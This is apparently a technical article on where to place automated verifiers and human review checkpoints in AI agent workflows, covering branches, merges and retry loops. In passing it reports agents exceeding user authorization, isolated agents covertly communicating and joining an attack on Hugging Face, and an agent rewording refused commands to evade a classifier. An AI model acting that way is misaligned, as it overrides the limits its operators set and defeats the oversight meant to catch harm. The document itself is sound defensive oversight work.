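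To test the placement rule, Ro and colleagues compared it with random and evenly spaced placement, using the same budget and verifier selection method. They report that Sherlock consistently reached higher accuracy with less budget, but they show the comparison in a chart and don't state the average difference. Their main result, an average accuracy gain of 18.3%, compares the whole system with no verification, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from good placement. Two of the three benchmarks in this evaluation also supplied the data for the placement rule, so the results are weaker evidence that the rule works on new kinds of tasks.

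Sherlock also saves time by letting downstream steps run while a verifier is still working. If the verifier changes the answer substantially, the system discards the work that depended on the original answer and reruns those steps. The table shows the resulting reduction in average time on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Reduction in time until the last step finished | Reduction in time until the last verification finished |
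|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (instructions that need several steps of reasoning) | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.9% | 48.7% |

The gains were less reliable for the slowest runs. At the 99th percentile on OMEGA, both reductions were only about 5%.

A verifier that runs in parallel with later steps doesn't block them, so the workflow has to wait for all outstanding verdicts before taking any consequential action.

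The experiments have other limits. The main model had 8 billion parameters and the largest verifier 70 billion, and both are far weaker than the models behind leading agents in 2026. Stronger models might correct more errors from earlier steps, which could change the ranking. The team also left out faults such as repeating a step or failing to stop. The formulas for running ahead depend on how far downstream a step lies, a distance that isn't fixed in a loop. Every result concerns the accuracy of an answer, and the step that matters most for accuracy may not be the one that can do the most harm.

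### When accuracy and harm point to different steps

Suppose an agent processes invoices in five steps. It reads the invoice, matches it to an order, sets the amount, sends the payment and, as its final output, writes a summary for the accounts department. Under Sherlock's rule, a single verifier would check the summary, and a second would check the reading of the invoice. The payment step is in the middle of the sequence and has a single input, so the rule gives it no priority.

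Fault injection could give the same ranking. If the agent pays an invoice twice but writes the summary from the order record, the summary doesn't change, so a test that scores only the final output won't detect the double payment.

The value formula reverses the order. Suppose 5% of summaries contain an error that causes a loss of 2 units, and 1% of payments contain an error that causes a loss of 1,000. If reviews miss 20% of errors and cost one unit each, reviewing 1,000 summaries would cost 1,000 units and prevent only 80 units of loss. Reviewing 1,000 payments would cost the same and prevent 8,000.

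A checkpoint just before the payment can also catch errors from earlier steps. If the agent misread the amount, the reviewer can notice the mistake as long as the request includes the original invoice. Without the invoice, the reviewer sees only a plausible number, and *d* may be close to zero.

Choosing checkpoints by accuracy and choosing them by harm sometimes give the same result. If a workflow ends by publishing a fix, its last step is also its consequential action, so both criteria select it. When the criteria select different steps, the developer can still inject faults but measure harm instead of accuracy. The agent would run in a test environment with simulated accounts, and the score would count money paid wrongly, records lost and messages sent to the wrong people. This score covers only the kinds of harm that the environment simulates.

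A reasonable order is to cover the consequential actions first and then use Sherlock's rule to place any remaining automated verifiers. Those verifiers can improve the work that reaches the human reviewer, even when they don't directly prevent harm.

### What factory inspection offers

Manufacturers have long faced a similar problem. A factory can inspect a part after every operation, but each inspection costs money. Inspecting only finished products saves on inspection, but scrapping a finished product is expensive. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) continues a 1986 survey by Raz and classifies 58 papers on where and how to inspect. In most of these papers, the best plan is the one with the lowest expected total cost, including inspection, repair or scrap, and defects that reach customers.

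Early work found that partial inspection is often unnecessary. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) showed that the cheapest plan lies at an extreme point, which leaves far fewer plans to compare. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (White, 1966) showed that under certain conditions the best plan at each stage is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it. At a single stage, if every further inspection adds the same cost and the same expected benefit, total cost changes linearly with the number of inspections, so inspecting everything or nothing minimizes it. For the same reason, it is best to review either all of the maintenance agent's fixes or none of them when the number of reviews is unlimited.

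Many of these papers find the best plan for a whole line using dynamic programming, which starts at the last stage and works backward. At each stage, it compares the cost of inspecting with the cost of letting defects continue, given the best decisions at all later stages. In a straight line, this accounts for the overlap between inspections without testing every combination.

Agent workflows are closer to what this literature calls non-serial production, where items can take different paths and a station can join the outputs of several others. Mandroli and colleagues list only six papers on general non-serial systems and four on assembly lines, in which every station passes its output to at most one other station. One of the six, *Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems* (Britney, 1972), uses absorbing Markov chains to trace how defective material moves through the network.

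An absorbing Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where some states, such as "shipped" or "scrapped", are final. If *Q* is the matrix of probabilities of moving between non-final states and *I* is the identity matrix, then (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each non-final state. For example, if 40% of the maintenance agent's tests fail and send the fix back for repair, each fix needs an average of 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 tests. To track errors as well, a developer can split each step into two states, one for sound work and one for work with an undetected error.

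Britney found the same all-or-nothing result in non-serial systems for a broad class of cost functions. Yum and McDowell (1981), in *The Optional Allocation of Inspection Effort*, allowed for mistakes by inspectors and found that the best plan may then inspect everything at a station more than once. But when total inspection is limited, all-or-nothing plans may no longer be best. The team with 250 reviews, for example, reviews half of the fixes. Queues can also make partial inspection optimal. *Optimal inspection effort and scheduling for a manufacturing process with repair* (1995) shows this by accounting for the extra load that inspection and repair put on a production stage.

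Several common assumptions in these models don't hold for agents.

| Common assumption in factory models | Situation in an agent workflow |
|---|---|
| Each stage has a known, constant defect rate | The error rate changes with the request, the instructions and the model version |
| Defects arise independently | One misunderstanding can cause errors at several steps |
| An item is either good or defective | An action can be partly right, or correct but beyond what the user authorized |
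| Customers recognize every defect | A data leak or a wrong record can go unnoticed |
| Inspectors have a fixed error rate | People may miss more errors after many requests |

Some papers relax these assumptions, for instance by treating the defect rate as random. The first row also suggests a better way to use partial review. In a simple factory model, all items at a stage look equally risky before inspection, so it doesn't matter which half an inspector examines. Agent actions differ visibly in their targets, amounts and permissions, so the team with 150 reviews for 300 fixes should use most of them on the riskier half. It should also review a small random sample of the other half to estimate how many errors it contains.

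Estimating the inputs was difficult even in a factory. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, applied a model of this kind at a Hewlett-Packard plant whose managers suspected they were testing too much. The researchers collected large amounts of data but could not estimate the inputs well enough to derive the best policy, partly because the defects arriving at a test depended on the earlier tests and the plant had data only for its existing policy. They settled for a simpler policy and applied it piecemeal, and their limited results suggested it easily outperformed the old one. A developer with rough estimates can likewise improve the placement of reviews without finding the best placement.

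### Reviewer attention as a budget

A limit on reviews is often a limit on human attention. If people pay less attention as requests accumulate, each added checkpoint lowers *d* at all the others. Anthropic has published data on this from its coding agent, Claude Code, which in manual mode asks the user for permission before certain actions, such as running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

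These rates alone can't show whether users review carelessly. If 2 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of all requests. A careless reviewer who rejected 3% at random would approve a lower share, 97%, but would catch only 3% of the harmful requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, but suspects from the high rate that many users approve by reflex.

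The company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so users don't approve everything automatically. They may look more carefully at a plan because it is less routine and easier to judge, or they may disagree with plans more often.

A better test is to insert requests that a reviewer ought to reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the request changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

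The study supports sending reviewers fewer requests. Suppose a session contains ten consequential actions, one of which is harmful. If the agent asks only about those ten, the reviewer might catch the harmful one about 17% of the time. If it also asks about 90 harmless actions, the reviewer has ten times as many requests to check. Assuming the harmful action is equally likely to come at any point, there is a 50% chance that it comes after the fiftieth request, and the average chance of catching it drops to about 11% or less.

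Too many requests can also lead people to turn reviews off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission requests altogether or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

The testers' miss rate may not apply to every reviewer. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose own database is at risk may be more careful. The article doesn't state how many testers had already answered 50 requests, and those who had may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Even early in a session, the catch rate was only 17%, so asking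 less often would not by itself make these reviewers reliable.

The automated check, called auto mode, uses a model called a classifier to decide whether to block actions that could do real damage. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. In the study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed.

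Two reviewers can also overlap in what they catch. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. For these testers and commands, adding a human check to the classifier would have helped very little.

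The classifier did worse on a harder test of 52 cases, collected by Anthropic, in which Claude had gone beyond what a user had authorized in real work. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic says auto mode may be a step backward for people who review every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

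## Parallel branches and merges

Where to put checkpoints around a merge depends partly on how often the parallel branches fail together. If three branches always make the same mistake in the same run, comparing their results at the merge won't reveal it, just as a second reviewer adds little if they miss the same errors as the first. If the branches fail in different runs, a comparison can catch the errors, but more runs will contain an error.

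### How risk adds up across branches

Suppose a developer modifies the maintenance agent so that its three database workers apply their parts of the change directly instead of preparing them for a merge. If each worker has a 5% chance of doing harm and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. For *n* independent branches that each have a risk *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5% per branch, it rises to about 40% with ten branches and 64% with twenty.

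If the branches aren't independent, this formula no longer holds, but the combined risk is still at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of the risks. Every run in which the riskiest branch does harm counts towards the combined risk, and the sum can be too high because it counts a run twice if two branches do harm in it. For the three workers, the combined risk is therefore between 5% and 15%. For branches with unequal risks of 1%, 2% and 10%, it is between 10% and 13%.

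The expected number of harmful branches is *n* × *p* regardless of how often the failures coincide, because expected values always add. The table shows this for 1,000 runs of the three workers.

| When the failures happen | Runs with any harm | Runs with harm in all three branches | Harmful branches in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the same runs | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Independently | About 143 | About 0.1 | 150 |
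| Never in the same run | 150 | 0 | 150 |

If every harmful branch causes the same loss, the expected loss is equal in all three rows. It differs when one branch's success can make up for another's failure. Suppose the workers update three copies of the same database, and any intact copy can restore the others. Disaster then requires damage to all three copies, which is 400 times as likely when the failures always coincide (5%) as when they are independent (0.0125%).

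*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a preprint on coordination between agents, includes the upper limit in a theorem. When *n* agents work on separate subtasks and the final step sees only their results, the group fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. The theorem also covers a central agent that checks every worker's output and detects an error with probability *d*, which cuts each branch's risk from *p* to *p* × (1 − *d*). At an 80% detection rate, each worker's risk falls from 5% to 1% and the combined risk falls from 14.3% to 3.0%. The theorem assumes that the workers' errors are independent and that the detection rate is similar across subtasks. The upper limit would hold without independence, but *d* would be much lower if the checker tended to miss the same errors that the workers make.

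### Why branches fail together

Parallel branches often use the same model, instructions and data. If the shared instructions give the address of the live database instead of the test database, every branch will write to the wrong one. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Most real cases lie between full independence and complete overlap. Suppose a shared cause makes all three workers fail in 1% of runs, and each worker also fails independently often enough to bring its total risk to 5%. The chance of any harm is then 12.5%, slightly below the 14.3% for independent workers. Assuming independence is therefore a fairly cautious way to estimate the chance of any harm.

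Assuming that branches make independent errors is dangerous when they answer the same question and the merge takes a majority vote. A two-of-three vote is wrong when at least two branches give the same wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers agree, so if each branch has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the vote is wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. With a 5% error rate per branch, the vote is wrong 0.7% of the time. If the errors are identical, it is wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single branch.

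Even a small overlap removes much of the benefit. If the shared cause occurs in 1% of runs, the vote is wrong 1.5% of the time, twice as often as with independent errors. A vote can also do worse than a single branch. If errors always affect exactly two branches at once, and each pair is equally likely to fail, each branch is still wrong 5% of the time, but the vote is wrong 7.5% of the time.

Voting is somewhat safer when a question has many possible answers, because branches that are wrong for different reasons may also disagree with each other. If no answer wins a majority, the merge can send the question to a person. This protection is weaker when language models choose the same wrong answer, and several studies have found that they do so far more often than chance would predict.

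An early example is *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had picked their wrong answers at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular one on a typical question. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. According to the paper, flawed test questions caused some of this agreement, so near-unanimity can also mean that the answer key is wrong.

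Using models from different companies doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, or about 22% of all the questions in the data. According to the paper, the two have no known publicly stated relationship. Errors overlapped more when models shared characteristics and when they were more accurate. The recorded characteristics explained 34% to 62% of the variation in overlap, so a developer can't predict overlap well from a list of model names.

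These percentages measure how often two wrong models agree, but a developer also needs to know how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes both. For each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it takes five answers from each of two models and compares all 25 pairs. It then divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number with at least one wrong answer. Leaving out pairs in which both answers are right prevents accurate models from seeming independent just because they rarely fail.

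A developer could apply this measure to branches by running each one several times on the same past requests. If two branches are each wrong 5% of the time, the measure would be at most 2.6% for independent errors and 100% for identical ones. It can also rise because some requests are hard for every branch. Errors that overlap for this reason weaken a vote as much as errors that overlap because the branches share a model.

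Branches can also become more alike when they see each other's work. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models working together reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to capable models writing more coherent and persuasive reasons, which makes other models more likely to defer to them. If a workflow relies on a vote, each branch should finalize its answer before it receives any of the others.

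The evidence on overlapping answers comes mostly from test questions. It is a good reason not to assume that agents are independent, but developers can't use it to estimate how often two agents with access to a live database would do harm in the same run.

### Communication that the graph omits

Branches with no arrow between them may still influence each other. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes agents from separate runs sharing discoveries and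 continuing each other's work.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, worked from a record that was missing a small part of the communication. The record was so large that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, which they describe as often unreliable. These limits affect the details more than the basic finding, which OpenAI's account supports.

A graph of those tests would have shown separate runs with no edges between them. A coverage search of that graph can't find a route from one run into another, and a reviewer who sees only one branch may not learn that its plan came from elsewhere. A cautious developer should treat any service that two branches can both read and write as a possible edge in each direction, then repeat the search. If the new edges create unguarded routes, the developer can separate the branches' access to the service or put a checkpoint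 directly before the consequential action.

### What a reviewer can see at a merge

Some merges wait for every branch and pass all the results on unchanged. Others take the first result to arrive, select one of several candidates, or combine the results into something new. The table shows how the type of merge affects a checkpoint before the merge (inside each branch), at the merge (after results arrive but before the merge passes anything on), or after it.

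| What the merge does | Reviewer before the merge | Reviewer at the merge | Reviewer after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for all results and passes them on | Sees one result and can stop that branch | Sees every result and can stop all later steps | Sees the same results, one step later |
| Takes the first result | Sees one result, and may change which branch finishes first | Sees only the first result, while other branches may still be running | Sees the first result and can stop only the steps that use it |
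| Selects one result | Sees one candidate, which the merge may discard | Sees all the candidates and can change the selection | Sees the selected candidate without its alternatives |
| Combines the results | Sees one part | Sees all the parts and how they will fit together | Sees the combined result, possibly without details from the parts |

None of these positions lets the reviewer undo what a branch has already done.

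Taking the first result is risky when one of the branches is a safety check. Suppose one branch drafts a reply to a customer and another checks the request for fraud. If the merge takes whichever finishes first, the reply can go out before the check is complete, so the merge has to wait for both. Taking the first result is also risky when branches separately attempt the same task, because the first to finish may have skipped its tests. Once the workflow has a result, it should also cancel the slower branches, which can otherwise keep acting after the reviewer has approved the chosen result.

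A merge that waits for all branches may have a timeout so that one stalled branch can't block the run forever. If the timeout expires, the request to the reviewer should list the missing branches. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees three results without an objection may not realize that a fourth, the security check, is missing.

When a merge selects one of several candidates, reviewing each candidate in its branch wastes effort on work the merge will discard. One review after the selection is enough if the discarded candidates have had no outside effect. A checkpoint at the merge is better when the choice itself matters, for example when the agent has chosen the fastest of three database changes and a slower one would be easier to reverse.

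A merge that combines results deserves particular attention because it can introduce errors that a checkpoint before it can't catch. Two parts may contradict each other, or the merge may lose one of two simultaneous writes. Ro and colleagues also found that steps with many inputs were more sensitive to faults.

### The case for one checkpoint at the merge

In the original maintenance agent, where the workers only prepare their parts, a single checkpoint at the merge covers all three routes to the database. The reviewer can compare the parts, and the workflow sends one request instead of three.

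A single checkpoint at the merge can also be about as effective as three separate checkpoints, one in each branch. Suppose each of three workers independently has a 5% chance of preparing a harmful part, and a reviewer misses 20% of what should be rejected. With a checkpoint in each branch, each worker's risk falls to 1%, and 3.0% of runs contain a harmful part. With one checkpoint at the merge, 14.3% of runs reach the reviewer with at least one harmful part, and the reviewer misses 20% of those, which leaves 2.9%.

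This calculation assumes that the reviewer examines the combined change as carefully as three smaller ones. If that takes three times as long, the merge checkpoint reduces the number of interruptions but saves no effort. If the reviewer hurries and the miss rate rises to 40%, then 5.7% of runs remain harmful. With ten or twenty workers, a single request may be too large for anyone to review well.

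The case for the merge checkpoint also depends on the branches doing nothing consequential before they reach it. In the changed version of the agent, where each worker applies its own part, the database may already be damaged when the reviewer sees the merged results. The checkpoint can still stop later steps, but it no longer protects the database. A coverage search would find this gap, because the routes to the three actions end before the merge.

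The reviewer also has to see the relevant details. Workers often send the merge a summary, which another model may shorten again. A worker that reports "updated the customer table, all tests passed" may have deleted a column that the tests don't use. The reviewer can't catch what the approval request leaves out, so ordinary software should copy the exact commands, recipients or amounts into the request from what the worker prepared. A model's summary can help the reviewer read this material but shouldn't replace it.

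### Harmless branches that are harmful together

The strongest reason to review at the merge is that some dangers don't exist in any single branch. Suppose one branch reads private customer records to find late deliveries, and another sends a status report to an outside supplier. Each action is allowed on its own. But if the branches share storage and the report includes results from the first branch, the supplier receives private data. Separate reviewers could reasonably approve each branch and still allow the leak.

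Payments can combine in the same way. If a company requires a review for any payment above $500, three branches can each pay the same supplier $400 without triggering a review, although the run pays $1,200 in total.

A checkpoint at the merge helps only if the branches' combined effect occurs after it. If the second branch sends its report before the merge, the reviewer discovers the leak too late. The sending step has to come after the checkpoint, even if the two branches can then no longer run fully in parallel. The reviewer also needs to know where the contents of the report came from, since a customer's name and address may look like ordinary delivery information.

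The number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 3 pairs with three branches to 45 with ten, and some harmful combinations involve more than two branches. Software can look for the known ones. For example, a developer can label each branch with what it may do, such as "reads private data" or "sends messages outside the company". Before a run, a program can then list every pair of branches that share storage and together have both labels, and require a checkpoint between the reading and the sending. Software can also check totals for money or deleted records across the whole run. The reviewer still has to look for combinations that nobody anticipated.

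### Preparing actions in the branches

A workflow can meet the conditions for a merge checkpoint by having its branches prepare actions without executing them. Each branch produces an exact description of its proposed action, such as a payment's recipient and amount or the commands for a database change. The merge collects these descriptions, the reviewer approves or rejects them, and a later step carries out the approved actions. As with any checkpoint, the branches must not hold credentials that would let them act without approval.

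LangChain's *Interrupts* contains a small example of this separation. A tool for sending email receives the recipient, subject and text from the model, then pauses and shows them to a reviewer, who can approve the message, cancel it or change any of the three fields. The code that sends the email comes after the pause. This example covers only one action in one tool. With parallel branches, the developer would collect the prepared emails at the merge, so that the reviewer could notice two contradictory messages to the same customer.

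The price is delay. Suppose the three workers take 2, 5 and 20 minutes, and any review takes 10 minutes.

| Arrangement | First part takes effect | Second part takes effect | Third part takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker acts without review | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| One review per branch, with a reviewer always available | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| One review at the merge | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

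Compared with separate reviews, the merge checkpoint delays the fastest part by 18 minutes and does not delay the slowest. If nothing useful can happen until all three parts are in place, as with many database changes, the extra wait makes no difference. If the parts are independent, such as refunds to three customers, two customers wait for the third customer's case.

The wait grows with the number of branches for the same reason the risk does. If each of 20 branches has an independent 5% chance of stalling for an hour, 64% of runs will have at least one stalled branch. The developer can let the merge continue after a timeout and send the late actions to a second review, but the second reviewer must also see what the first one approved. After a long wait, the workflow must also recheck outside facts before it acts.

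Some actions must happen before the merge because the branch needs their results to continue. For example, a worker may have to create a temporary server to run its tests. If the action costs little and is easy to undo, the branch can perform it without a review. If it is consequential, it needs its own checkpoint inside the branch, in addition to any checkpoint at the merge.

### Independent and centrally coordinated agents

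*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) is the main controlled comparison of parallel agents with and without a central check. Its third version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks cover financial analysis, web research, office work, software repair, command-line work and planning in the game Minecraft. All arrangements had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

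In the independent arrangement, three agents worked without communicating, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized arrangement, an extra agent, the orchestrator, divided the work among three worker agents, checked their results and combined them over up to five rounds. In the decentralized arrangement, three agents debated until they reached a consensus. The hybrid arrangement was like the centralized one, but the workers could also communicate directly with each other.

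| Arrangement | Average success rate | Extra turns compared with a single agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | None | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The last column shows trace-level amplification, which the study defines as the extra work caused by coordination failures and estimates from the text that the agents produced during a run. The figure for independent agents does not mean that they produced 17 times as many wrong results. The study also reports task-level amplification, the failure rate of a group divided by that of a single agent, which is about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the average success rates in the table, this ratio is 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralized ones.

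*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the figures 17.2 and 4.4 in connection with its theorem. However, the theorem limits the amplification for three agents to 3, so 17.2 can't be the ratio of failure probabilities that the theorem describes. If the two figures were failure rates, their ratio would imply that the orchestrator catches about 74% of errors. The success rates show a much smaller benefit, with failures falling from 63.0% of tasks to 53.7%.

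The study does have more direct evidence that checking helps. Compared with a single agent, factual errors were 22.7% lower on average in the three arrangements where agents checked each other's work, and 4.6% higher with independent agents. Logical contradictions fell from 16.8% with independent agents to 9.1% with centralized ones. Omissions of information the agents had already established fell from 24.1% to 8.3%, so a merge does not always lose detail. However, the study measured omissions in the agents' own reasoning, not how much a human reviewer would learn from the merged result.

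Centralized agents did better than independent ones on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was the command-line benchmark, where centralized agents scored 19% below a single agent and independent agents scored 2% above it. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, centralized agents scored 81% higher than a single agent and independent agents scored 57% higher. On the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, centralized agents scored 50% lower than a single agent and independent agents scored 70% lower. Avoiding parallel branches may be the best way to reduce their risk on tasks of that kind.

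The comparison can't isolate the effect of the check, because the orchestrator also divided up the work and could send it back for another round, and centralized agents took more than twice as many turns as independent ones. In the study's statistical model, trace-level amplification had no significant direct association with success once the other measures were included. But the model was unlikely to separate amplification from those measures, because it used a single amplification value for each arrangement across all benchmarks.

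The study also tested three newer models on the web-research benchmark. Centralized agents again beat independent ones with all three, by 4 to 13 percentage points. Independent agents did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but slightly better with the two Gemini 3 models. The study's formula for choosing an arrangement picked the right one in 87% of held-out cases from the original models. For the newer models, it always recommended the hybrid arrangement, which was never the best.

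Mixing models brought little improvement. Of the 13 mixed groups tested on the same benchmark, the centralized ones scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below groups made up only of the stronger model. The decentralized ones gained 2 points, which the study attributes largely to the stronger model in each group. Developers who mix models to make their errors less alike may therefore lose more accuracy by including the weaker model than they gain from the variety.

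Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, and all the models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. The study measured only task success, not harm. It supports comparing the branches before passing their results on, but it doesn't show that a human checkpoint at the merge would stop harmful actions.

### Several reviews pending at once

Checkpoints inside parallel branches can leave several requests open at once, each with its own identifier. In LangChain's LangGraph, a program can answer them together by collecting the replies in a list that pairs each identifier with an answer, then resuming all the paused nodes with one call. LangChain introduced this feature in *LangGraph v0.4* and, in the announcement, recommended it for parallel tool calls whose interrupts arrive out of order.

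The developer has to write the code that asks reviewers for replies. One of the sample programs in LangChain's documentation reads only the first pending interrupt and returns an answer without an identifier. That works when requests come one at a time, but it is wrong for parallel reviews. A slow reviewer on one branch can also hold up work that others have already approved, so the team needs to see how long each request has been open and who is responsible for it.

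Answers are more likely to be matched to the wrong questions when a single node contains several. According to a reply in *Auto resuming challenges in langgraph*, a thread on LangChain's forum, LangGraph then matches answers to questions by their order within the node. Since the node runs again from its beginning when it resumes, the questions have to come in the same order each time. For example, if a node requests approval to delete table A and then table B because a search returned them in that order, and the search returns B first when the node resumes, LangGraph could apply the approval for A to B. Sorting the tables by name before requesting approval would prevent this, as would giving each deletion its own node.

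A developer can also specify the format of a reply, for example a required true-or-false decision and an optional note. If the format is defined as a Python type, recent versions of LangGraph check the reply against it and raise an error if it doesn't fit. The program can then submit a corrected reply. If the format is a plain JSON Schema, a standard way to describe the structure of data, LangGraph passes it to the reviewer's software but does not enforce it.

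Matching each answer to the right branch doesn't help reviewers notice harmful combinations. If one person approves access to customer records and another approves a message to a supplier, neither has approved the two together. The review screen should show all open requests from the same run side by side, along with what reviewers have already approved. A button that approves every pending request at once would save time but make it easy to approve a combination without reading it. Where the branches can affect each other, reviewers should still review the prepared actions together at the merge.

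## Retry loops: how risk adds up over iterations

A retry loop resembles parallel branches, except that the attempts run one after another and the outcome of each decides whether there will be another. The maintenance agent has two retry loops. In the sub-workflow, it tries to apply the database change until an attempt succeeds, and any attempt can damage the database. In the repair loop, it rewrites a fix until the tests pass. A failed fix does no damage because the agent hasn't published it, but the tests may eventually pass a fix that is wrong. The chance of harm during an attempt and the chance of accepting a wrong result grow differently over repeated attempts, so a developer has to calculate them separately.

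### Harm during an attempt

Suppose each iteration does harm with the same probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* iterations does harm is then 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ, as with independent parallel branches. If *e* is 5%, this chance passes one half at the 14th iteration.

Most loops don't run a fixed number of times. Suppose that after a harmless iteration the loop repeats with probability *r* and otherwise ends. Let *H* be the chance that the loop does harm at some point. The current iteration does harm with probability *e*. If it is harmless and the loop repeats, the chance of harm from then on is again *H*. Therefore *H* = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *r* × *H*, which gives *H* = *e* / (1 − *r*(1 − *e*)).

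The database sub-workflow takes four attempts on average, which corresponds to *r* = 0.75. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing harm, the chance for the whole loop is 0.01 / 0.2575, or about 3.9%. The table shows how this changes with *r*.

| Chance of repeating after a harmless iteration | Average iterations if none does harm | Chance of harm in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.0% |
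| 75% | 4 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 10 | 9.2% |
| 99% | 100 | 50.3% |

As long as the total risk is small, it is close to *e* times the average number of iterations. But the number of iterations varies widely. With *r* = 0.75, if no harm occurs, one loop in ten runs at least nine times, and nine iterations carry a risk of about 8.6%.

### When the risk changes between iterations

The formulas above apply only when every iteration has the same risk. If the risk varies, the chance of harm is 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₙ), where *e*ᵢ is the risk in iteration *i* given that all earlier iterations were harmless.

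A fixed rule, such as a database permission that blocks deletion, can keep the risk at zero however many times an agent retries the same command. An agent that rewords the command after each refusal gets a new chance with each version, at least if the check depends on wording. Anthropic's command classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's study. If its misses on five versions of a command were independent, the chance that at least one version got through would be 44%. Its misses on similar versions are probably correlated, so the true figure is likely between 11% and 44%.

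The total risk also depends on how much risk varies between requests. Suppose half of all requests are safe no matter how often the agent tries, and each attempt at the other half has a 10% chance of doing harm. The average risk in the first iteration is 5%, as in the earlier example. But the total risk over 14 iterations is 39% instead of 51%, and it can never exceed 50%. Of the runs that get through 14 iterations without harm, 81% involve a safe request, so the average risk in the 15th iteration is only 1.9%. In a log of these runs, the risk would appear to fall with each iteration, although it never changes for any single request.

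Risk can also rise with each iteration if attempts leave something behind, such as a half-applied change or a longer and more confusing history for the model to read. If the risk starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point per iteration, the chance of harm over ten iterations is 43%, compared with 9.6% if the risk stays at 1%.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) shows how far off the constant-risk formula can be. The experiment tested how well a model with 8 billion parameters chose a suitable tool from a pool that included misleading ones. In a single round, the model chose well at most 50% of the time, with 95% confidence. Over ten rounds, with any wrong choice counted as a failed trial, this upper limit fell to 20%. If each round had an independent 50% chance of success, only 0.1% of trials would have passed all ten. Close to 18%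 did, so failures were concentrated in some of the trials, even though the test adapted the misleading tools to the model's previous choice.

### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Most of the evidence on this question concerns ordinary task failure. METR has measured how often agents complete tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that these results fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would take to do the task. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance at a one-hour task would have a 25% chance at a two-hour task.

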